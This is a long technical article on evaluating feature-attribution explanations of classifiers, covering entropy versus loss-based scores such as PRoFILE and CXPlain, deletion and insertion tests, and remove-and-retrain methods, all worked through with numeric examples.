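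The change in entropy can differ greatly from the change in loss. Suppose a picture shows an 8 and the predictor gives 8 a probability of 0.95. Masking region A lowers that probability to 0.5, while masking region B lowers it to 0.05, and the predictor then answers 3.

| | Probability of 8 | True loss | Rise in true loss | Entropy | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.95 | 0.05 | | 0.20 | |
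| A masked | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| B masked | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 0.20 | 0 |

B is by far the more important region by true loss, but its entropy score is zero because entropy depends on how confident the predictor is, not on which class it favours. The score is exactly zero only because 0.95 and 0.05 sum to 1, but entropy can also underrate B at other probabilities. If masking B left a probability of 0.2, the entropy would rise by 0.30, still less than for A, while the true loss would rise by 1.56.

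Better training would not fix this. An 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3, and most pictures in the data that look like that are 3s, which the predictor classifies correctly, so a low estimated loss is right for them. The estimate is wrong for this picture only because it was an 8 before masking, and the estimator receives only the masked version.

The flu patient's record has the same problem. Masking sneezing lowers the probability of flu from 0.8 to 0.4, and masking headache lowers it to 0.6. Those two probabilities have the same entropy, so both symptoms score +0.17. But the true loss rises by 0.69 when sneezing is masked and by 0.29 when headache is masked, and the diagnosis reverses only in the first case.

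### Keeping the original prediction as the reference

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) uses entropy to find out which features make a predictor uncertain. In one example, input X determines the average of an outcome and input Z determines its spread. Ordinary Shapley values assign all the importance to X, while entropy-based values assign importance to Z, which a user would need to judge how far to trust a prediction.

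They also discuss cross-entropy scores, which compare the output after features are removed with the original output. Both kinds of score average the loss over the possible labels, so neither needs the true label. The entropy score weights the labels by the prediction after removal, while the cross-entropy score weights them by the original prediction. For region B, the original prediction gives label 8 a probability of 0.95, so the average loss after masking is 0.95 × 3.00 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 2.85. Subtracting the original entropy of 0.20 gives a score of 2.65. Region A still scores 0.49, so B now ranks first.

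CXPlain also avoids the class-flip problem, at least in its training targets. Schwab and Karlen computed each target by masking a training example while keeping its original label, so masking B in an 8 gives the full rise in loss. The explanation model then learns from many pictures similar to the one being explained. If 95% of them are 8s and 5% are 3s, masking B changes the loss by an average of 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65, the same as the cross-entropy score. CXPlain then converts the changes to shares, but B's share is still much larger than A's.

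CXPlain's model receives the whole input, while PRoFILE's estimator receives each masked input separately and so has no record of the original class.

Watson and colleagues note that positive and negative contributions can cancel in their scores. Exact cancellation is rare in theory, but they warn that near-cancellation may be common in practice. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, treat attributions of the prediction, the loss and the entropy as answers to different questions. They also show that a single entropy for a forecast with several outputs does not show where the uncertainty lies. For example, an input might affect only how the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m. depend on each other. A loss estimator has the same limitation because it combines the error on all outputs into one number.

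### Why PRoFILE's digit demonstration worked

In a demonstration, Thiagarajan and colleagues took an 8 × 8 test image that the predictor classified as a 2 and set each of its 64 pixels to zero in turn. PRoFILE's estimated losses had a different scale from the true losses but ranked the pixels in the same order. Masking the ten highest-ranked pixels together changed the prediction from 2 to 9.

This is compatible with the class-flip example, because the scores came from masking one pixel at a time and the prediction changed to 9 only when ten pixels were missing. Masking one pixel usually changes a prediction only a little, so the correct class keeps most of the probability. In that range, lowering its probability raises both the loss and the entropy. With two classes, the two measures give exactly the same order as long as the correct class stays above 0.5.

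The danger is greater when a single feature can reverse the prediction, as a symptom or a large region of a photograph might. A test that masks one image of a digit pixel by pixel is therefore weak evidence about those cases.

A simple check would be to also rank the features by the change in entropy and see whether the estimator's ranking is any better. Thiagarajan and colleagues compared PRoFILE with LIME, SHAP, CXPlain and DeepSHAP but not with entropy, so their results do not show whether the loss estimator adds anything to the predictor's own probabilities.

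### Masked and shifted inputs

The theorem is about averages over the data distribution, so it guarantees nothing about a single input. If one patient in a thousand has an unusual record, an estimator can be badly wrong about that patient with almost no effect on its average error.

It also guarantees nothing about inputs outside the distribution, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle. An estimator could match the self-entropy estimate on every real photograph and return almost any value for the masked copies. PRoFILE's scores would then match neither the change in entropy nor the change in loss, and could score region B correctly only by chance.

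Distribution shift can make the self-entropy estimate unreliable. Rabanser and Papernot found that a classifier's confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right as damage to CIFAR-10 images increased. They found the same problem on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital. PRoFILE's estimates rose on more heavily damaged images, but that does not show whether the estimator correctly ranks the features within one image.

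### Explaining a wrong prediction

Suppose the picture with a 0.95 probability of being an 8 is really a 3 with some stray strokes. The true loss is 3.00. Masking A lowers it by 2.30 and masking B lowers it by 2.94, so B contributed most to the error. The entropy scores are still +0.49 and 0, because they don't depend on the label. A developer who used them to find the source of the error would get the wrong sign for A and miss B.

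The cross-entropy score recovers only part of the information the label would provide. It ranks B first, at +2.65, which correctly identifies what drove the answer but does not show that the answer was wrong.

An error predictor can get the sign of a feature's score right if the mistake is part of a pattern. Suppose a flu predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to patients with sneezing, headache and no fatigue, but only 10% of them have flu. Their average loss is 1.47, and an error predictor that has learned this will give a high estimate for the whole record. Suppose also that 30% of patients with the same record but no sneezing have flu, and the flu predictor gives them 0.4, for an average loss of 0.63. If masking sneezing makes the record look like theirs, the estimated loss falls by 0.84, and sneezing correctly gets a negative score.

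In this case, the predictor's probabilities are also wrong for a recognisable group, so a developer could use the error predictor's finding to correct them. Once they are corrected, the error predictor loses its advantage over self-entropy. An error predictor that uses only the record cannot detect a mistake that follows no pattern, such as predicting flu for a patient who has typical symptoms but happens not to have it.

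More recent work on wrong predictions uses the true label directly. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LIMA, which divides an image into regions and searches for an order in which to reveal them. For a misclassified image, it looks for a small set of regions that makes the model give the correct class when the rest are hidden. The hidden regions may include distractors, which lower the model's confidence in the correct class. On misclassified images, the highest confidence reached with LIMA was on average 86.1% higher than with the best earlier attribution methods.

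Chen and colleagues also found that interactions between regions become more complex when a model is wrong. This especially affects CXPlain and PRoFILE, because masking one feature at a time can miss two distractors when either alone is enough to cause the mistake. LIMA's search requires the correct class, so it suits a developer studying past mistakes better than a doctor who doesn't yet have a diagnosis.

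### Training the estimator changes the predictor

The worked examples rely on an accurate estimator, but when Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained theirs on squared error, it collapsed to predicting the average loss. If an estimator returns the same number for every input, masking a feature never changes its output, so every feature's importance is zero. Such an estimator would usually do worse than self-entropy, which varies with the predictor's confidence.

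The ranking objective avoided this collapse and also changed the predictor. Narayanaswamy and colleagues fine-tuned the image network VGG-16, with and without an attached loss estimator, on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions in eight categories. Training with the estimator raised balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, from 73.1% to 77.9%, averaged over three random splits of the data. Accuracy varied between splits by about 0.6 points without the estimator and 1.5 points with it, so the gain is unlikely to be chance.

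They also trained networks on five of the categories and tested how well the networks' confidence separated those lesions from the other three. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. Joint training raised the score from 56.3% to 65.3%, and from 82.6% to 92.2% on clinical images of healthy skin. These tests used a separate detector based on the predictor's own probabilities, so joint training improved the predictor and not just the attached estimator. This fits Gollakota and colleagues' suggestion that a loss head can influence how the prediction head learns.

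A more accurate predictor might give different diagnoses from the classifier a hospital already uses and rely on different parts of the image, so PRoFILE's explanations of the new predictor would not apply to the existing classifier.

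## How do deletion and insertion tests grade an explanation?

Deletion and insertion tests check an explanation of a deep network against the network's behavior, because its real reasons for a prediction aren't known. If a feature mattered to a prediction, hiding it should change the output. A deletion test therefore hides the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the predicted class loses probability.

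### From pixel flipping to RISE

An early version is pixel flipping, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues used on images whose pixels had only two possible values. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) gives the general procedure, which ranks the pixels by relevance and then overwrites them one at a time with zero or a random value, starting with the most relevant.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs. They replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random noise, stopped after 100 blocks (15.7% of the image) and averaged the drop in the class score over all the steps. They also ran the test with the blocks in random order. On one of their three photo collections, a gradient-based ranking did worse than the random one, which its score alone would not have shown.

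*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the names "deletion" and "insertion". Its explanation method runs the predictor on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the class probability was high. At the time, researchers often graded maps of these kinds of scores against boxes that people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road would then be faithful, but grading it against the box around the car would lower its score.

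Their deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important.
2. Run the predictor on the whole image and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to zero and run the predictor again, repeating until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels masked, and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

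The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A larger area is better here, because the class probability should rise quickly.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred background in the insertion test because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of real pixels on a plain background for a balloon, and blurring avoids the sharp edges that cause this. They use zeros in the deletion test because a blur hides too little: a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

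### Calculating the areas

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a dog, and an explanation divides the photograph into four regions. It ranks the head first, then the body, the tail and the grass. A worse explanation ranks them in the opposite order. These invented probabilities show what happens as the tester masks the regions:

| Regions masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
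|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Grass first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so its area is a quarter of the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For the head-first ranking, the four averages are 0.75, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. They add up to 1.60, so the total area is a quarter of that, or 0.40.

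For insertion, the tester starts with everything masked and restores the regions:

| Regions restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Grass first | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The numbers are the same because restoring the head first produces the same pictures as masking the grass first, in reverse order. This requires both tests to use the same replacement value, so it would not hold for RISE, which uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

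An area of 0.40 means little without a comparison. If each region added a fixed amount to the probability, random rankings would average 0.50, the area under a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, recommend measuring the area between the curve and this line. They show that random rankings average zero on this measure when features contribute independently, but not necessarily when features interact. The insertion area minus the deletion area is a safer measure because random rankings average zero whether or not features interact, as long as both tests use the same replacement value. The head-first ranking scores 0.19 on this difference, and the grass-first ranking scores −0.19.

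The areas also depend on the predictor, as the first published scores show. They come from ImageNet photographs and two standard image networks:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

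RISE has the best score in every column. All four methods have better insertion scores but worse deletion scores on ResNet50, the more accurate network, so Petsiuk and colleagues' statement that the values are better for ResNet50 is true only of insertion. One likely cause of the worse deletion scores is that a more confident network starts with a higher probability, which raises the whole curve. Areas are therefore useful only for comparing explanations of the same predictor. The table also has no random ranking, so it does not show how much of each score a random order would get.

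### The log-odds drop

CXPlain's and PRoFILE's evaluations don't use a curve. Schwab and Karlen masked the top 10% of pixels in MNIST digits and the top 30% in ImageNet photographs, all at once, and measured the fall in the log-odds:

log-odds drop = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the probability before masking and q is the probability after it. A larger drop means a better explanation. Thiagarajan and colleagues used the same formula, but the share of features they masked varied by dataset. In their artificial data, for example, they masked the top 25%.

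Masking half of the dog photograph according to the head-first ranking lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, a log-odds drop of 3.04. Masking half according to the grass-first ranking lowers it only to 0.7, a drop of 1.35.

The score at a single cut-off depends only on which features are in the top group, not on their order. Suppose another explanation ranks the body first and the head second, and masking the body alone lowers the probability to 0.8. After two steps the same two regions are missing, so the log-odds drop is again 3.04, but the deletion area is 0.45 instead of 0.40 because the probability fell more slowly. Curves can also cross, which a single cut-off doesn't show. One ranking may start with the most important feature and follow it with unimportant ones, while another starts slowly and catches up, so the ranking that scores better at 10% may score worse at 30%.

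A good argument for measuring the drop in log-odds comes from logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the drop from masking several features is the sum of their separate drops. Drops in probability do not add up this way because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

But log-odds also magnify changes near 0 and 1. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds by 2.31, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers them by only 1.25, although the second fall reverses a two-class prediction and the first would hardly matter. Choosing log-odds over probability cannot change which method wins on one image at one cut-off, because a lower probability always means lower log-odds, but it can change which method wins on average across several images. For example, if one method produces only the first fall on one image, and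 another produces only the second fall on a different image, the first method wins on average log-odds and the second wins on average probability. Thiagarajan and colleagues report medians, which limits the influence of a few extreme images.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work with text usually report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 with the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the tester removes the top-ranked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when the tester keeps only those words, so lower is better.

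An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a film review that calls a movie great, superb and beautiful. Suppose a classifier gives the whole review a 0.98 probability of being positive, and the explanation names only "great". If that word alone yields 0.95, sufficiency is an excellent 0.03. If the review without it still yields 0.97, comprehensiveness is a poor 0.01, because the other two adjectives keep the prediction positive.

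Both measures need a rule for how many words to keep or remove. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Zhou and Shah average over every possible number of words, from none to all:

comprehensiveness = average of [f(x) − f(x without its top k words)]

sufficiency = average of [f(x) − f(top k words of x alone)]

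Here f is the probability of the predicted class. This comprehensiveness formula is Samek and colleagues' average drop, applied to words. For the dog photograph, the head-first ranking has drops of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so its comprehensiveness is their average, 0.48. Its sufficiency is 0.33.

Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals the average height of the insertion curve minus that of the deletion curve. On movie reviews, Zhou and Shah found a difference of 0.006 for random rankings, close to the theoretical value of zero.

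### Choices that change the score

Two papers can both report a "deletion test" and have measured quite different things:

| | Units masked | Share masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 9 × 9 pixel blocks | 15.7%, in 100 steps | Average drop in class score |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Pixels | All, in steps | Area under probability curve |
| Schwab and Karlen | Pixels | 10% or 30%, at once | Log-odds drop |
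| Thiagarajan and colleagues | Table columns or superpixels | A fixed share, at once | Log-odds drop |

Testers also need to report the replacement value, since it can change which method scores better, and the step size, since it can hide a difference between rankings. If the tester masked two regions of the dog photograph at a time, the head-first and body-first rankings would both score 0.40.

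Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. PRoFILE can mask a whole superpixel and score it directly, but CXPlain and DeepSHAP score pixels. Thiagarajan and colleagues therefore combined the pixel scores within each superpixel, but they do not say whether they added or averaged the scores. Adding would favour large superpixels, and averaging would favour small ones with a few high-scoring pixels.

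The tester also has to choose which class's output to track. Samek and colleagues used the predicted class, which requires no labels and suits a test of what drove the output. If the tester tracked the true class instead, a wrong prediction from a two-class model would reverse the result. Schwab and Karlen define p only as the classifier's output, which for a two-class model could mean the probability of the predicted class or of one fixed class.

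Finally, some methods give negative scores to features that counted against the prediction. Suppose LIME correctly gives a fence in the dog photograph a large negative score. Ranking by signed scores puts the fence last, but ranking by absolute values puts it near the top. The fence is then masked early, which raises the probability of a dog and worsens LIME's grade even though its score was correct. Schwab and Karlen used absolute values. If they also ranked pixels by them, this could have hurt LIME and SHAP, but not CXPlain, whose scores are never negative.

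Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for authors and reviewers, which they present as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. It covers most of these choices: the output under study (probability, log-odds or loss), the grouping of features, signed or absolute scores, and the replacement value. It also includes sample sizes, random seeds, and at least one measure each of fidelity and of how stable the explanation is when the input changes slightly.

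The checklist has no separate item for the test's step size, its cut-off or a random ranking. One of its sample reports gives an insertion area of 0.74 for an image classifier but includes none of the three, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

### Agreement with a simpler model

Some papers use "fidelity" differently. For methods such as LIME, which fit a simple surrogate model, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes fidelity as how well the surrogate's predictions match the predictor's on the examples used to fit the surrogate. If the two agree on 95 of 100 examples, fidelity is 95%.

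A surrogate can agree with the predictor while relying on different features. Suppose a flu predictor uses only sneezing, and the patients in the sample who sneeze are the same ones who have headaches. A surrogate that uses only headache would agree with the predictor on every patient. A deletion test would expose the mistake, because masking headache would leave the predictor's output unchanged. LIME reduces this risk by hiding features at random, which produces records with one symptom but not the other.

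Surrogate agreement can't measure the fidelity of CXPlain or PRoFILE, because their second models don't make predictions that can be compared with the predictor's. A claim that either method has higher fidelity than LIME must therefore rest on another measure. The published comparisons use the log-odds drop.

### When the method resembles the test

When a prediction is correct, the feature that raises the cross-entropy loss most when masked also lowers the predicted class's probability most. Ranking this feature first gives the deletion curve the lowest possible first point, and both CXPlain and PRoFILE are designed to find it.

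Zhou and Shah prove a similar result for occlusion. No ranking can beat occlusion's on a test that removes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the predicted class changes. The same is true of a test that correlates each word's score with the effect of removing that word alone, because occlusion's scores are those effects.

A good deletion score is weaker evidence than it seems for a method designed to find features whose removal changes the output, because the test measures the same thing, often with the same replacement value. The test is less closely matched to what LIME and SHAP are designed to measure, because they use many combinations of hidden features.

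Interactions between features determine how far this advantage extends beyond the first removal. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, or to the log-odds as in logistic regression, ranking features by the effect of masking each one alone gives the best possible order for the whole curve. With interactions, that order can stop being the best, as in this example adapted to deletion from Hama and colleagues. A predictor outputs 10, and masking feature 1, 2 or 3 alone lowers the output by 3, 2 or 1. Features 1 and 2 overlap, so masking both lowers it by 3.5 instead of 5.

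| Order | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The second order has the smaller area because, once feature 1 is masked, masking feature 2 lowers the output by only 0.5, while masking feature 3 still lowers it by 1. The Shapley values of the three features are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so ranking by them also mistakenly puts feature 2 ahead of feature 3.

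Saturation, where one feature can stand in for another, is an even worse problem. In the film review, all three adjectives can rank near the bottom, and the deletion curve stays flat until the tester masks the last one. Features that work only in combination cause the opposite error. Masking either one removes the whole effect, so both rank high, although masking the second has no further effect.

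Zhou and Shah measured the consequences on movie-review sentences with an average length of 19 words. Their results include a direct search, which looks for the ranking with the best possible difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

| Ranking | Class changes after one removal | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 0.682 | 0.033 |
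| SHAP | 23.0% | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Direct search | 25.0% | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| Random | 3.4% | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Occlusion performs best when the test removes one word, but falls well behind LIME and SHAP when it removes many. Sliding-window occlusion also came last in the RISE comparison. CXPlain and PRoFILE share this weakness because they also score features one at a time. Their advantage should be greatest when the test removes few features or the features interact little.

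The direct search tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and continues until every word has a place. It took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only the best partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts the test as a measure of quality would use another method.

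One reason for caution is that, in their own experiments with known answers, the ranking with the best deletion and insertion scores was not the best at finding the words the model had learned to use. They gave reviews random labels and altered common words to match, for example by changing every article to "a" for one label and "the" for the other. A model trained on these reviews had to rely on the altered words to do well. When both labels had altered words, 65% of SHAP's top-ranked words came from the relevant groups, against 63% for LIME, 60% for the direct search, 40% for occlusion and 27% for a random ranking. Occlusion probably did badly because the alterations affected about a quarter of the words in each review, so removing one clue left several others in place.

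## Can a removal test be trusted when masking creates unfamiliar inputs?

A photograph with 90% of its pixels overwritten is unlike anything in an image classifier's training data. If the classifier gets it wrong, the lost pixels may have held information it needed, or the image may have been too unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this unfamiliarity in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks of the same design reached 63.53% when they trained on photographs altered in the same way. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the first network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike its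 training data.

Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution inputs. CXPlain and PRoFILE both use such inputs to produce explanations. CXPlain's training targets come from the predictor's losses on masked examples, and PRoFILE runs both the predictor and the loss estimator on masked copies. A deletion test then creates more of these inputs by masking features again to grade those explanations.

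The two errors can reinforce each other. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a network correctly detects a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the network's prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. If blacking out a single irrelevant region had this effect, CXPlain's target for that region would be high, because masking it would raise the loss. A deletion test that also used black patches would then wrongly confirm that the region was important.

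### How the replacement value changes the ranking

If a deletion test measured only lost information, the choice of replacement value should matter little. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, varying only the replacement. They tried 11 kinds, including single colours such as black or the dataset's average, random noise, pixels shuffled within the image, and scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much that someone could choose a replacement to make a favoured method win. Deletion was just as unstable on a vision transformer, another type of image network.

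In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement. They suggest that the earlier tests looked stable because they left out the replacements that remove the most information.

Even a simple model can show this instability. Suppose a linear model computes 3A + B from features A and B. For an input with A = 1 and B = 5, the output is 8.

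| | Weight | Value | Change if set to zero | Average change if noise between 0 and 1 is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 1 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Feature B | 1 | 5 | −5 | +0.5 |

Setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value from the model's output, so the best deletion order puts B first. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE always find this order for a linear model. If noise is added instead, the effect depends only on the weight. They conclude that the best methods are then plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both rank A first. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

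The second proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the output in this example, but a lower output scores better in a deletion test. Adding noise to A first gives outputs of 9.5 and then 10, while starting with B gives 8.5 and then 10, so ranking by weight, which puts A first, scores worse. The result would hold for noise that lowers the features on average. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on weight times value in one test and on weight alone in the other, so a single ranking can't generally be best for both.

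CXPlain and PRoFILE also mask one feature at a time. On a linear model, they should therefore share occlusion's advantage when the tester uses the same replacement value as they do, at least if the prediction is correct and the second model is accurate. They could lose that advantage if the tester uses a different value.

### Removing information without making strange images

Insertion rankings changed much less than deletion rankings on ResNet-50, but this is not evidence that insertion is more reliable. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each image was to the network by comparing the network's internal features for that image with those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data, because the deletion curve is highest at the start, when the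 image is almost whole.

The insertion test starts from a fully masked image, so it favours explanations that restore a recognisable image in the fewest steps, whichever replacement the tester chose for the masked pixels. The ranking can therefore be stable across replacements without being faithful.

A good replacement would remove information and still leave an image of a kind familiar to the network. None of the 11 replacements did both. Those that removed more information, measured by the fall in the network's raw class scores, also made the images less familiar. Many did not work as empty input, because the network confidently predicted a class even when the whole image consisted of the replacement.

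An image generator that fills a masked region realistically can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the well-known example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. Masking the snow should change the prediction, but the generator paints more snow into the gap. In another example, one explanation selected pixels at random and another in a structured way. The generator rebuilt nearly the same image from both, so their deletion scores were the same.

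Their solution is to design a replacement image for each network. They start from an image with the dataset's average mix of fine and coarse detail, and rearrange that detail until the values in the layer just before the output are as close to zero as possible, which leaves the network almost nothing on which to base a prediction. These images look very different for different networks, which supports the idea that no single colour is neutral for all of them.

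This replacement struck a better balance than the other 11, but the comparison partly favoured it by design, because an image that silences the last hidden layer will produce low class scores. It is also neutral only as a whole image, so a patch of it in the middle of a photograph could still create edges that the network responds to. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimisation isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

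### Removing features and training again

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method being tested, and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then train networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Since these networks have learned what the replacement looks like, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Each level needs five networks to average out the randomness of training, so grading one method on one dataset takes 25 training runs.

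When the network was retrained, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. This held on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. All three methods had appeared to work without retraining. Only two techniques clearly beat the random ranking. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squared gradients and the other takes their variance.

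To test ROAR, Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They then ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

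But this example can also count against ROAR. All 16 features share a source of noise, and the original model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it. Removing them hurts the model because it was relying on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the other four features. ROAR correctly finds that the label can be predicted without the 12, but this is a fact about the data. A faithful explanation of the original model should still give them some importance.

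Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the explanations, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall. The earlier flu predictor used only sneezing, although headache always came with it. If ROAR removes sneezing, the new predictor will learn to use headache and do just as well, so a faithful explanation of the original would look worthless. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

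ROAR also can't be used to evaluate an individual explanation, because each new network is trained on a whole dataset of inputs, each masked according to its own explanation. A doctor couldn't use it directly to decide whether to trust the explanation for one patient.

### When the mask reveals the class

Retraining can also give a good explanation a bad score. If an explanation outlines a bird accurately, replacing the bird with a flat colour leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the removed pixels wrongly appear unimportant.

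Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, and found that the masks held almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. They conclude that this leak of class information affected many earlier evaluations that used a fixed replacement value, including those by Hooker and colleagues and by Petsiuk and colleagues.

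Rong and colleagues propose an alternative called ROAD, for "remove and debias", which fills each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise. This makes the edge of the hole hard to detect. They found that different versions of the removal test agreed more closely with each other when they used this filling. ROAD also skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Without retraining, the test again applies to the original predictor, but the first objection also returns to the extent that the filled images are still unfamiliar.

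*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared rankings of explanation methods across a wider range of networks and datasets and found ROAD no more consistent than simple alternatives. The rankings could differ greatly with the network, the dataset or the test protocol, so a method that ranks first on one kind of network may have no advantage on another. Rankings were, however, remarkably consistent between different stages of the same training run.

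ROAD is also limited to images, because its filling relies on neighbouring pixels usually being similar. Adjacent columns in a patient's record, such as "sneezing" and "age", may have no such similarity.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. A retrained network will fail only when both pixels are removed, so ROAR gives an explanation the same score whichever pixel it ranks first. GOAR instead shifts the whole image a small distance against the direction of the attribution, then uses an image generator to make the result realistic again. Like ROAR, it retrains the network, so it evaluates a different model from the one being explained.

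### Does a better score mean more information about the model?

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) bases its criticism of ROAR on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without using the model or the image therefore can't make the map more informative about the model. If blurring improves the ROAR score, a better score alone does not show that a map contains more information about the model.

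They give an example with two pixels. The first determines the label and the second is random. The attribution map marks whichever pixel the model uses, which is the first pixel half the time and the second pixel the other half. Suppose someone then processes every map so that it always marks the first pixel. The processed maps no longer depend on the model, but removing the pixel they mark always destroys the label information, so they score better on ROAR than the accurate maps.

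The effect also appears on real images. Song and colleagues processed nine kinds of attribution map on three datasets at three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons in each test:

| | Improved by blurring | Improved by max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score nearby, which also makes a map smoother.

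I don't think these counts settle the matter. The data-processing inequality limits how much information an attribution map contains, but it doesn't limit how well the map ranks the pixels. Averaging several noisy measurements adds no information either, yet the average is usually a better estimate than any one of them. Blurring could improve a noisy map in the same way, and a good test should then give the blurred map a higher score.

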